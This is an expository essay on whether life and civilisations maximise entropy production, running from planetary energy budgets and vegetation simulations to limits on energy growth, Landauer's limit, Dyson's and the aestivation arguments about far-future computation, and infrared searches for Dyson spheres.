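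The Moon reflects less sunlight but gives off most of its heat from a hot day side, where the ground can reach about 380 kelvin. Adding up the day side point by point gives about 0.85 watts per kelvin.

| | Sunlight received (watts per square metre) | Share reflected | Entropy production (watts per kelvin per square metre) | Entropy production per watt received (milliwatts per kelvin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
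| Earth | 340 | 30% | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| Moon | 340 | 11% | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| Venus | 650 | 76% | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Mars | 147 | 25% | 0.4–0.5 | 2.8–3.4 |

The difference between the Earth and the Moon is too small to draw conclusions from. If the Moon kept its colour but had a lifeless atmosphere that spread its heat evenly, it would produce entropy at about 1.07 watts per kelvin, more than the Earth does. *A Photon Force and Flow for Dissipative Structuring* gives a higher figure for the Earth, 1.25, but much of the gap comes from a different method of calculating the entropy that radiation carries, which would raise the Moon's figure too.

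In an online exchange with Tyler, Shulman asked whether the Earth really generates much more entropy than Venus. The Earth produces about 40 per cent more per square metre, even though Venus receives nearly twice as much sunlight, because Venus's bright clouds of sulphuric acid reflect most of the light. *Survival of the Likeliest?*, a magazine-style article in a biology journal, states that the Earth degrades sunlight more efficiently than either Venus or Mars. This is right about Venus, but each watt of sunlight that reaches Mars produces at least as much entropy as a watt that reaches the Earth, because Mars is colder.

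A better way to isolate the effect of life is to change the plants and leave everything else alone. Kleidon and Fraedrich describe climate simulations that do this for the Earth's land:

| | Desert everywhere | Present vegetation | Rainforest everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed at the land surface (watts per square metre) | 124 | 130 | 129 |
| Cloud cover | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| Evaporation (thousand cubic kilometres a year) | 31 | 73 | 108 |

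Present-day plants more than double evaporation, but the ground absorbs only 6 watts per square metre more sunlight than in a desert world. Averaged over the whole planet, this is less than 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Covering the land in rainforest adds nothing, because the extra moisture forms clouds that reflect more light. Kleidon and Fraedrich suggest that vegetation might settle at the level where absorption, and therefore entropy production, is highest. The figures are compatible with this, but the difference between 130 watts per square metre with present-day plants and 129 with rainforest is too small to be good evidence. The simulations also leave out life's long-term effects on the air's composition.

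### Grazed grass and buried coal

Shulman also objected that animals often reduce dissipation. At any moment, much of the world's grassland and fertile ocean is not photosynthesising, because herbivores have eaten the plants. Organisms also store energy instead of using it, for example in acorns and fossil fuels. He granted that creatures that find untapped energy tend to multiply, but thought this tendency was too weak to predict how much of the Earth's surface would be green, or whether our descendants would use up the solar system's resources quickly or make them last.

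Food-web models support his point about herbivores. Meysman and Bruers (2010), in *Ecosystem functioning and maximum entropy production*, modelled life in seabed mud, where microbes feed on dead matter sinking from above. In every model, living mud produced more entropy than dead mud. But when they added predators that ate the microbes, the stable state was no longer always the one that produced the most entropy. More food did not always raise entropy production either. Bruers had found the same in his chemical food web.

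Grazing may matter less to the planet's total dissipation than Shulman's example suggests. Photosynthesis on land captures roughly 150 terawatts (trillion watts), about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The rest becomes heat whether or not anything is growing. Grazing therefore affects the total mainly by changing how much sunlight the ground reflects. According to Kleidon and Fraedrich, short green plants reflect about 17 per cent of sunlight, moist soil 10 to 25 per cent and dry soil 30 to 35 per cent. Grazing a dry plain to bare earth thus reduces dissipation considerably, but exposing dark, wet soil may increase it.

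Tyler replied that herbivores extend life's reach underground, where plants can't live, and that they eventually led to oil drilling, international flights and nuclear power. He doubted that a planet without herbivores would dissipate more. He acknowledged that organisms build up stores, but said that they also eat them and that ecosystems use up everything they can.

This reply, like the defence of the principle that counts a redwood's dissipation over centuries, depends on choosing a long period. Plant-eating animals lived on land for some 300 million years before anyone drilled for oil. If a benefit can arrive that late, no measurement made today can count against the principle. Coal is also an awkward case for Tyler, because the ecosystems that formed it left it unused for about 300 million years. Most of the carbon that ancient organisms left in the rocks is too thinly spread to be worth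 burning, so it will probably stay there.

### Two decades of satellite data

In *Planetary Energy Flow and Entropy Production Rate by Earth*, Thimsen (2024) tested the principle on the whole planet, including human society. Satellite measurements show that the sunlight absorbed by the Earth increased by about 1,000 terawatts, or nearly 1 per cent, between 2002 and 2023. Cloud cover also fell from about 68 to 67 per cent, which could explain part of the increase. When Thimsen included the heat building up in the oceans, he calculated that entropy production rose by 1 to 2 terawatts per kelvin. Without that heat, entropy production stayed about the same.

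Thimsen concluded that the results were consistent with both the maximum power principle and the maximum entropy production principle. But he would have accepted either a rise, as the Earth approached its maximum, or no change, if it was already there. Only a fall would have counted against the principles. He attributes past falls to outside shocks, such as volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, but this explanation does not fit the recent ice ages well. For most of the past million years the Earth was colder than today and had more ice, which reflects sunlight. The usual explanation for the timing of the ice ages is slow changes in the Earth's orbit, which barely alter the total sunlight it receives in a year.

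Human energy use did not directly cause the rise. It grew by only six or seven terawatts during those two decades, and the total, about 20 terawatts, produces entropy at a rate of less than 0.1 terawatts per kelvin. People can change the planet's entropy production much more by altering clouds, ice or the colour of the land than by burning fuel.

Thimsen makes two testable forecasts. He expects large solar farms in deserts to succeed, because dark panels absorb more sunlight than sand, and he expects attempts to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the air to fail. The success of desert solar farms would be weak evidence for his view, since they may succeed because they make electricity cheaply. A long-running programme to reflect sunlight would be stronger evidence against it, because people would have chosen to make the Earth dissipate less.

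### Energy use per person

A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Earl Cook estimated in 1971 how much energy people in different societies used in total, including energy from fuel and work animals. His figures come to about 240 watts per person for early hunters with fire, 1,260 watts in north-western Europe around 1400, 3,700 watts in England in 1875 and 11,100 watts in the United States in 1970.

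The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson sees this as part of a much longer trend. He measures "energy rate density", the energy that flows through each kilogram of something every second, and finds higher values in things that appeared later in cosmic history and that he considers more complex. His values, in watts per kilogram, are roughly 0.0002 for the Sun, 0.09 for plants, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain and 50 for modern society.

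The figure for society depends on which mass is counted. Chaisson divides the energy society uses by the mass of its people, leaving out their buildings, roads and machines. These weigh about a trillion tonnes, and including them reduces the figure to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, less than for a plant. Energy rate density is also a poor measure of complexity. A mouse uses about twenty times as much energy per kilogram as an elephant, and a car engine at full power uses far more per kilogram than a brain. A rise in energy rate density does not imply a rise in total energy use, because a civilisation that shrank its machines could use more energy per kilogram but less in total.

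World energy use roughly quadrupled between 1965 and 2023, according to statistics from the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry. Growth averaged about 2.4 per cent a year, though it has been slower since 2010. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from population growth, and the rest came from each person using more.

In many rich countries, however, energy use per person has stopped rising. In the United States it fell from about 12 kilowatts in the late 1970s to a little over 9 kilowatts in the early 2020s. In Britain it has fallen by about a third since 2000. This is partly because rich countries now import goods whose manufacture uses energy elsewhere. Better technology has also helped. An LED bulb, for example, gives as much light as an incandescent bulb for about a sixth of the power. Demand for heating is also limited, because few people want to heat a house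 further once it is warm.

This is evidence against the idea that societies use as much energy as they can afford, because people in these countries grew much richer over the same decades. It is weaker evidence against the maximum power principle. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* stresses that this principle, like Lotka's original idea, is about useful energy. A country that replaces its light bulbs, for example, may get more light from less electricity.

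Computers may change the trend, because demand for computation has no obvious limit, unlike demand for heating, which levels off once homes are comfortable. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030, mainly because of AI. That is an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024 and 108 in 2030, or about 0.2 and 0.5 per cent of the 20 terawatts that humanity uses today. If data centres kept growing at that pace, they would use 20 terawatts by the late 2060s. They are unlikely to grow so fast for so long, because that would require building and paying for the power stations. But a small sector whose demand has no natural limit could make total energy use grow again even if everyone's other needs were met, much as a single insatiable goal can dominate an agent's use of resources.

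### How long growth can last on one planet

At 2.3 per cent a year, energy use grows about tenfold every century. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,100 times what people use now, so the time until human energy use matches it is

ln(6,100)/ln(1.023) ≈ 383 years

Waste heat would cause trouble much earlier. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, or 1,900 terawatts over the whole Earth. The table shows how long human energy use would take to reach this level and two higher ones, starting from 20 terawatts.

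| Growth per year | As much heating as doubled carbon dioxide | All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 years | 880 years | 3,070 years |
| 1.5% | 310 years | 590 years | 2,050 years |
| 2.3% | 200 years | 380 years | 1,340 years |

If human energy use released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Its emission temperature would rise from 255 to 303 kelvin, and its average surface temperature would probably exceed 60 °C.

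In 2024, the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam studied this problem for any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use. They found that if energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year, the planet would probably become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth. They reached this conclusion whether the energy came from the star or from sources on the planet, such as nuclear fuel.

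Cleaner power stations, such as fusion reactors, would not avoid the limit, because they also give off waste heat. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. But they can't capture more sunlight than arrives, and long before they captured all of it, they would take the light that plants need. Growth can continue past this point only if people move most of their energy use into space, where the waste heat doesn't warm the Earth.

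Energy use might also level off long before heat becomes a problem. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If everyone then used as much energy as an American does today, the total would be about 96 terawatts, nearly five times the present figure but less than 0.1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

In 2025, the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra and his co-authors developed ten scenarios for the Earth over the next thousand years and worked out how people would meet their needs in each. Three scenarios have no growth, two settle into a stable state after a collapse, and one alternates between growth and collapse. Growth continues in the other four, but only one grows fast enough to lead to settlement of other stars. The researchers chose the scenarios to cover a wide range of possibilities, so the share of scenarios with a given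 outcome is not its probability. Stability on Earth wouldn't rule out expansion, because a small group could leave and keep growing elsewhere.

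## Calculations of how a far-future civilisation would spend its energy

If some of our descendants leave the Earth and take control of many stars, they might use up the solar system at different rates. Shulman listed four in his exchange with Tyler, each suited to a different aim.

| Rate of use | An aim it would suit |
|---|---|
| As fast as possible | Enjoying as much as possible now |
| At the rate that best speeds settlement | Holding the most territory |
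| Slowly, to get more computation | Proving as many theorems as possible, however long it takes |
| Slowly, to support a small population with long lives | Keeping one society going for as long as possible |

All four civilisations need resources, so instrumental convergence predicts that they will gather them. We can't predict how fast they will use those resources unless we know what they want, or whether a race with rivals forces them to use the resources early.

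The rates at which a civilisation could use energy vary enormously. The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over ten billion years, which, if people could store all of it, would power humanity at its present rate for about 2 × 10²³ years.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Most calculations about the far future estimate how much computation a store of energy can support. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the capacity to process and store information is a good measure of how much value a civilisation could create.

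The basic price comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has only one possible state after a reset. The reset lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of something else must rise by at least that much. The limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin and a hundredth of that at 3 kelvin.

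Today's computers use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses a figure of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for one switching event in a 2023 chip, over 200,000 times the limit at room temperature.

A computer can avoid many erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then running the steps backwards. Such reversible computing has no minimum energy use per step. But errors still occur, and correcting them means erasing bits, so even a perfect computer eventually uses up its store of energy.

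A civilisation can get some of the benefit of cold without waiting. According to *Slysh haloes* (Garrett 2026), an object 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is would settle at about 12 kelvin, where each joule erases 25 times as many bits as at 300 kelvin. But cold surfaces radiate heat slowly. A flat panel needs about 0.001 square metres to get rid of one watt at 300 kelvin, and 425 square metres at 12 kelvin. It is therefore better to compute hot and close to the star if building material is scarce, and cold if energy is scarce. Garrett thinks we can't tell in advance which shortage a real civilisation would face.

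By the same arithmetic, the version of the entropy claim about total production conflicts with the version about the rate. A joule released at 3 kelvin carries a hundred times as much entropy as one released at 300 kelvin. A civilisation that saves its energy and computes at low temperatures would therefore produce more entropy in total than one that uses its energy quickly at higher temperatures, but it would do so far more slowly.

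### Thinking for ever on a finite store

In 1979, in lectures published as *Time Without End*, the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could go on forever with a limited amount of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure rather than a particular material, and that a creature rebuilt to run at half the temperature would think at half the speed. Each thought would also take half the energy, so its power use would fall to a quarter. By cooling step by step, life might have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy.

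But cooling also makes it harder to get rid of waste heat. Dyson showed that the most heat a body can radiate is proportional to the cube of its temperature. Halving the temperature cuts the heat the creature produces to a quarter but cuts the heat it can radiate to an eighth, so below some temperature it would overheat.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature thinks for part of the time and radiates all the time. Let its temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t⁻ᵖ, where t is the age of the universe. Then

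thoughts ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt

energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt

The number of thoughts grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and the energy stays finite if p is more than 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8, which meets both conditions. The table is for a creature that starts today at 300 kelvin and fully awake. One unit of thinking is the amount it would do in 13.8 billion years if it stayed at that temperature and never slept.

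| Age of the universe (today = 1) | Temperature | Time awake | Thinking done so far | Share of all its energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 9.5 K | 3% | 36 units | 68% |
| 10⁸ | 0.3 K | 0.1% | 396 units | 90% |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.0003 K | 0.0001% | 40,000 units | 99% |

On this schedule, a society as complex as humanity today could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

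Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a civilisation can't keep thinking forever on a finite store of energy. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that doesn't thin out as space expands. In such a universe, faint radiation from the cosmic horizon keeps everything from cooling below about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Once life has cooled that far, the energy needed for each thought stops falling, so a finite store supports only finitely many thoughts.

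Krauss and Starkman also raise problems that don't depend on the cosmological constant. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock to wake it. The clock uses energy, and because it has a limited number of parts, it will eventually break while nobody is awake to mend it. A civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is also finite. It must eventually erase old memories, which uses energy, or repeat the same thoughts. Even so, Krauss and Starkman calculate that creatures with metabolisms like ours could in principle last for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

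In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney defend Dyson for the case where the energy driving the expansion slowly weakens. The minimum temperature then keeps falling, in many models fast enough for Dyson's schedule to work. They call part of their reply speculative, and they accept that memory would still be finite, so life might be immortal although no individual could be. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* reports John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik's argument that slight differences in how fast the universe expands in different directions would create temperature differences that could power a computer indefinitely.

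The two sides disagree about whether a civilisation that uses energy sparingly could survive forever or only for a very long time. Neither suggests that using energy quickly would allow it to have more thoughts.

### Waiting for a colder sky

Sandberg and his co-authors argue that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather its resources, then sleep until the universe is colder. The microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, is now at 2.7 kelvin, and its temperature will halve roughly every 12 billion years as space expands. They estimate that in about 1.4 trillion years, after a hundred halvings, it will have fallen by a factor of about 10³⁰, to the minimum set by the cosmological constant. Each joule would then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. They call this strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and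 offer it as a reason why we see no aliens.

The factor of 10³⁰ is a best case, because a working computer heats itself. If a civilisation of fixed size uses 16 times less power, its temperature halves, and its stored energy allows only twice as many erasures. The table applies this to a supercluster of galaxies whose ordinary matter is all converted into energy. Sandberg and colleagues give the powers and temperatures below the first row, and the numbers of bits follow from Landauer's formula.

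| Plan | Power | Temperature | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute under today's sky | Any that keeps the computer near 3 K | 3 K | 6 × 10⁸⁴ |
| Finish within 10³³ years, in case protons decay | 6 × 10²¹ watts | 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Run at a temperature that hardware might stand | 10¹⁰ watts | 10⁻⁸ K | 2 × 10⁹³ |
| Run at the coldest temperature possible | 10⁻⁷⁵ watts | 10⁻³⁰ K | 2 × 10¹¹⁵ |

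(The paper gives 10⁸⁰ for the second row, but its own power and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰.)

In the last row, a pause of about 10¹⁷ years would follow every erasure. The paper treats the third row as more realistic, because below 10⁻⁸ kelvin quantum effects rather than heat cause most of the errors, and further cooling no longer helps. The gain over computing today is then a factor of about 300 million. The civilisation would use energy so slowly that a region more than 300 million light-years across would run on the output of one large power station.

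*On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* points out that radiation from sources such as decaying protons and evaporating black holes could keep the universe above its minimum temperature for far longer than the microwave background would.

### How patient would it have to be?

While the sky cools, a stored joule gains value at about 6 per cent per billion years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the civilisation discounts the future by less than about one part in 17 billion a year. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.99, or even 0.999999, would spend its energy now.

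Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation able to pause its own minds would not experience the wait. If it discounts by the time it experiences, a trillion years asleep would not reduce the value it places on later computation. But a sleeping civilisation can still lose its energy store to an accident, a thief or a revolt. Suppose it must wait 300 billion years for a 300-million-fold gain. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent per billion years, the store has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving, and waiting is well worth it on average. If the chance is 10 per cent per billion years, the store's chance of surviving falls to about 2 in 100 trillion, and the civilisation should compute now.

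The argument also works only if the civilisation has an insatiable goal that computation can serve. A civilisation that wants to cover its planets in gardens needs warmth and light, so a colder sky would help it very little unless it could recycle nearly all the heat the gardens gave off.

### Heat need not go into the sky

Charles Bennett, who helped found the theory of reversible computing, and his co-authors Hanson and Riedel accept Landauer's limit in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), but deny that it gives a reason to wait. They object that the aestivation argument assumes a computer must dump its entropy into the background radiation, when today's universe has many other places to put it.

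A civilisation could run an engine between two identical insulated tanks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and use it to power a machine that erases bits. The entropy of the bits goes into the colder tank, and the process can continue until both tanks reach 250 kelvin. No heat escapes, so the temperature of the sky makes no difference and the civilisation gains nothing by waiting. In the paper's terms, one bit of negentropy (the gap between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have) can erase one bit of error at any time.

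The sky matters once the tanks are equally warm, because only heat flowing out of them can then do more work. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that a civilisation has reason to wait only once it controls all the matter within reach and has used up every difference in that matter.

Their formulas also show how much computing may be left at that point. By letting the tanks cool to the temperature of today's sky, the civilisation could then erase about 390 times as many bits as it erased between the two tanks. Waiting until the sky is ten times colder would raise that to about 4,100 times. These figures assume, as they do, that a tank's heat capacity stays the same as it cools. So the civilisation can start work at once, but in this example most of its computing still depends on the cold, and it would be foolish to let its heat escape early.

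They reply that the civilisation could build insulated boxes around some of the background radiation and use them as extra tanks. It would keep control of the entropy and could go on computing, without giving up any later gain, until it ran out of matter to build with. They admit that their model leaves out much of how an expanding universe affects radiation, and that a more realistic model might change the conclusions of both sides.

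I find the rebuttal convincing against the claim that a patient civilisation must be inactive, but it doesn't give a civilisation a reason to burn energy quickly. On either account, a thrifty civilisation should avoid letting a star's light escape into space as waste heat.

Bennett and colleagues add another reason to compute slowly. Driving a computation forwards causes a kind of friction, and the energy lost per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. But errors build up as time passes, so the best pace balances the two. If errors were a hundred times rarer, the best pace would be ten times slower and each step would use a tenth as much energy.

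Both papers favour gathering matter early. The rebuttal adds the cooling of the sky as a reason, because even lukewarm, inert matter becomes a source of power once its surroundings are colder than it is.

### What is lost by waiting

Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light, so a civilisation that lies dormant until the universe is colder wastes starlight in the meantime. How much this matters depends on its technology. The Sun will turn only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light during its life, so a civilisation that could convert all matter into energy would lose very little. If it could only fuse hydrogen, the lost light would be about a seventh of what the Sun's hydrogen could yield. If it could only collect starlight, it would lose nearly everything, since the Sun will die before the sky's temperature has halved.

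Storing starlight for later would be difficult. Garrett notes that chemical stores hold about one electronvolt per atom. At that density, a carbon battery that could hold one year of the Sun's output would weigh about 250 times as much as the Earth. A civilisation with no better store has a good reason to use starlight as it arrives, whatever its long-term plans. It might do better to take the star apart and keep the hydrogen.

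Distant galaxies are also becoming unreachable. Krauss and Starkman estimate that in about 150 billion years, light from everything outside our local supercluster will arrive stretched by a factor of more than 5,000, and that after two trillion years it will be undetectable. A civilisation that wants to use those galaxies has to set out long before then. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that settlers travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 1,900 times as much matter as one supercluster holds, and settlers at 99 per cent of light speed about 69,000 times as much.

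This is a reason for a civilisation to travel early, but not to burn the matter it finds straight away. The gain from reaching more matter multiplies the gain from using it later.

A civilisation that wants all its members to stay in contact would have to bring distant matter home, using part of it as rocket fuel, because colonies in separate clusters will eventually lose touch for ever. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it could end up with about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, but that only 7.7 per cent of the reachable matter would be left. A patient civilisation that values contact between its members might therefore burn more than nine-tenths of its resources early on.

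The universe itself may impose a deadline. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, combined a large galaxy survey with other measurements and found compelling evidence that dark energy, the name for whatever drives the accelerating expansion, is weakening. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) sets out three possible futures:

- dark energy recovers its strength and finally tears everything apart;
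- it fades towards zero, and the universe expands for ever at a slowing rate;
- it becomes negative, and the universe collapses.

Fading dark energy would help Dyson's plan, but a collapse would ruin it, because the sky would warm up again and each thought would take more energy. In one model that Gialamas and colleagues tested, the data gave a 93.8 per cent preference for dark energy turning negative, which could lead to a collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, but stresses that the measurements need checking. A civilisation that expected a collapse would want to use its energy before the sky began to warm, but it would still have billions of years to do so.

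### What an entropy maximiser would build

We can test Tyler's theory by asking what a very capable civilisation would do if it produced as much entropy as possible. Lineweaver and Egan (2008), in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics*, trace the free energy that life uses back to gravity. A large cloud of cold gas has low entropy despite being spread out, unlike ink dispersed in water, because gravity can still pull the gas together. As the gas collapses, it gives off heat and flings some material outwards, and these carry away more entropy than the collapsing part loses. The collapse also makes the centres of stars hot and dense enough for fusion, which produces sunlight.

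If the collapse goes far enough, it ends in a black hole, with an entropy of

S = 4πkGM²/ħc

where M is the mass, G the gravitational constant, ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c the speed of light. The table compares this with other things that could be done with the Sun.

| Use of the Sun | Entropy, in units of k |
|---|---|
| Use all the light it will ever emit and release it as heat at 300 K | 3–4 × 10⁶⁴ |
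| The same, with the heat released at 3 K | 3–4 × 10⁶⁶ |
| Convert its whole mass into radiation at 3 K | 4–6 × 10⁶⁹ |
| Crush it into a black hole | 10⁷⁷ |

A civilisation that ran its industry on all the Sun's light for ten billion years would produce less than a trillionth of the entropy of one black hole. Lineweaver and Egan write that even turning all the matter in the universe into 3-kelvin radiation would produce only about 1 per cent as many photons as the microwave background already contains.

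A black hole's entropy depends on the square of its mass, so the same amount of matter produces more entropy when it falls into a larger hole. Two equal holes that merged without losing mass would have twice the entropy they had apart. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has the mass of about four million Suns. A rock some 400 metres across falling into it would produce as much entropy as the ten billion years of industry in the first row. Matter falling in at one kilogram per second would produce entropy millions of times as fast as a civilisation using the Sun's entire output at 300 kelvin.

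An entropy maximiser would spend its time pushing stars into black holes. It would have little reason to build factories, and no reason to build minds except those needed to move the stars. This is very different from what instrumental convergence predicts, since matter inside a black hole can't be used to grow gardens, prove theorems or make paperclips.

Nobody today can move stars, as a defender could point out, but a civilisation that had settled a galaxy would have far fewer such constraints. If it still chose to run computers or grow gardens, its own wishes would be the main constraint left.

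Such a civilisation might still find some black holes useful. Matter gives off a lot of energy as it spirals in, and the largest holes are much colder than today's sky, which in principle makes them good places to dump waste heat. But heat as cold as the hole itself would enter very slowly, because its waves are longer than the hole is wide.

Once the sky has become colder than a black hole, the hole slowly evaporates into a thin gas of photons, which has even more entropy than the hole did. This takes about 10⁶⁷ years for a hole with the Sun's mass, and it happens without any help from a civilisation.

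## Astronomical searches for large energy users

If civilisations converge on using the energy of stars, some may have done so on a scale that telescopes can detect. In 1960, Freeman Dyson proposed a way to find them. He expected a civilisation seeking more energy to build collectors around its star until they caught much or all of its light. Astronomers call such an arrangement a Dyson sphere, although it would more likely be a swarm of satellites than a solid shell.

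Unless the civilisation stores the energy or beams it away, the collectors must radiate as much power in waste heat as they absorb in light. A complete shell of radius R around a star of luminosity L, radiating from its outer surface, settles at the temperature

T = (L/4πσR²)^(1/4)

where σ is a constant of nature. Around the Sun, at twice the Earth's distance, this comes to 278 kelvin, or 5 °C. An object at that temperature glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, in the infrared. Even a partial swarm would stand out. If it caught a tenth of the Sun's light and radiated at 300 kelvin, the Sun would look only a tenth dimmer to the eye but about sixty times as bright at 12 micrometres.

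The method works on civilisations that do not want to be found. Its main weakness is that natural dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared.

### Searches of whole galaxies

A civilisation that spread through its whole galaxy could change the galaxy's colour. In 1999, James Annis looked for galaxies that were fainter than their other properties implied. He examined 163 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation could be taking more than about 75 per cent of the starlight.

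Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, extended the search to about 100,000 galaxies using infrared data from NASA's WISE satellite. They modelled each galaxy as only old stars and waste heat, so infrared light from dust counted as waste heat from technology. Even so, no galaxy appeared to be turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty galaxies appeared to exceed 50 per cent, and they presumed that bursts of star formation explained them all. For a civilisation that generated its own energy instead of using starlight, the limit on waste heat is looser, at 5.7 times the output of the galaxy's stars.

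WISE would miss a very cold swarm. In 2016, Brian Lacki searched data from the Planck satellite for galaxies enclosed behind screens only slightly warmer than the microwave background. He found none among about three million galaxies. The result applies only to completely enclosed galaxies.

Radio waves can also help distinguish a civilisation's waste heat from dust heated by young stars. Both would give off infrared light, but the heaviest young stars also produce radio waves when they explode. *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021) compared infrared and radio emission in about 16,000 galaxies and found no clear signs of a galaxy-wide civilisation.

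Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculated the most waste heat that each of 19,617 nearby galaxies could be giving off. The typical maximum was about 2 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They then used the standard rule that if a search of N galaxies finds nothing, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/N of all such galaxies have the feature being sought. For this sample the limit is about 1 in 6,500.

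That figure is sound for outputs greater than all the starlight of the Milky Way. Huang and colleagues give almost the same limit for civilisations that use only a fifth of the starlight, but their calculation leaves out the roughly 980 galaxies bright enough in the infrared to be giving off that much waste heat. Any host would be among them. The limit therefore assumes that dust explains the infrared brightness of all 980, which is likely, but the survey does not show it.

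Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, accounted for dust directly in a much smaller sample of 129 galaxies. They modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, using its brightness at up to 24 wavelengths. A swarm removes as much visible and ultraviolet light as it adds in the infrared, but unlike dust, it does not necessarily redden the remaining light. They tested the method by adding artificial waste heat to the real measurements and trying to recover it. They could detect a swarm that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies that had stopped forming stars, but in spirals it had to use about 20 per cent. Including waste heat in the model did not better explain the measurements for any of the 129 galaxies.

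A search could easily mistake the hot dust around the central black hole of the galaxy M77 for a swarm's waste heat. Under a model that allowed for a swarm, waste heat accounted for 18 per cent of the galaxy's starlight. When Curtis and colleagues left out the centre, the figure fell to 10 per cent, with an uncertainty range that extended almost to zero.

| Search | Galaxies | Share of starlight a civilisation would have to use | Result |
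|---|---|---|---|
| Annis (1999) | 163 | About 75% | None found |
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 | 85%, or 50% if the fifty reddest are natural | None above 85% |
| Lacki (2016) | About 3 million | All of it, at very low temperature | None found |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | About 2% in a typical galaxy | Upper limits only |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | 4–5% in quiet galaxies, about 20% in spirals | None found |

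### Seven stars out of five million

Searches within the Milky Way can look for a civilisation that has reached only one star. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began with about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. They compared the stars' visible and infrared brightness with more than 220,000 models of partial Dyson spheres, each of which caught at least a tenth of its star's light.

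| Stage of the search | Stars left |
|---|---|
| All stars in the sample | 5,000,000 |
| Detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres | 320,000 |
| Close match to a Dyson sphere model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, strong variability or unreliable distance | 5,137 |
| Clear infrared signal | 368 |
| No visible problem in the images | 7 |

Of the 361 stars that failed the final inspection, 328 had another object overlapping them in the images. The seven that passed, labelled A to G, were all red dwarfs, and in the best-fitting models a swarm caught between 3 and 16 per cent of the star's light. No known process easily explained the extra infrared light, but Suazo and colleagues did not claim to have found Dyson spheres, which they said brightness measurements alone could hardly prove.

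Astronomers soon began finding distant galaxies behind the stars. WISE images are so blurred that a star and a galaxy a few arcseconds apart look like one object (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some galaxies have a bright central black hole hidden behind so much hot dust that they are nearly invisible except in the infrared. Such a galaxy behind a red dwarf can look like a Dyson sphere. Radio surveys had found sources near A, B and G. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) presents sharper images of the source near G, which show that it is a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

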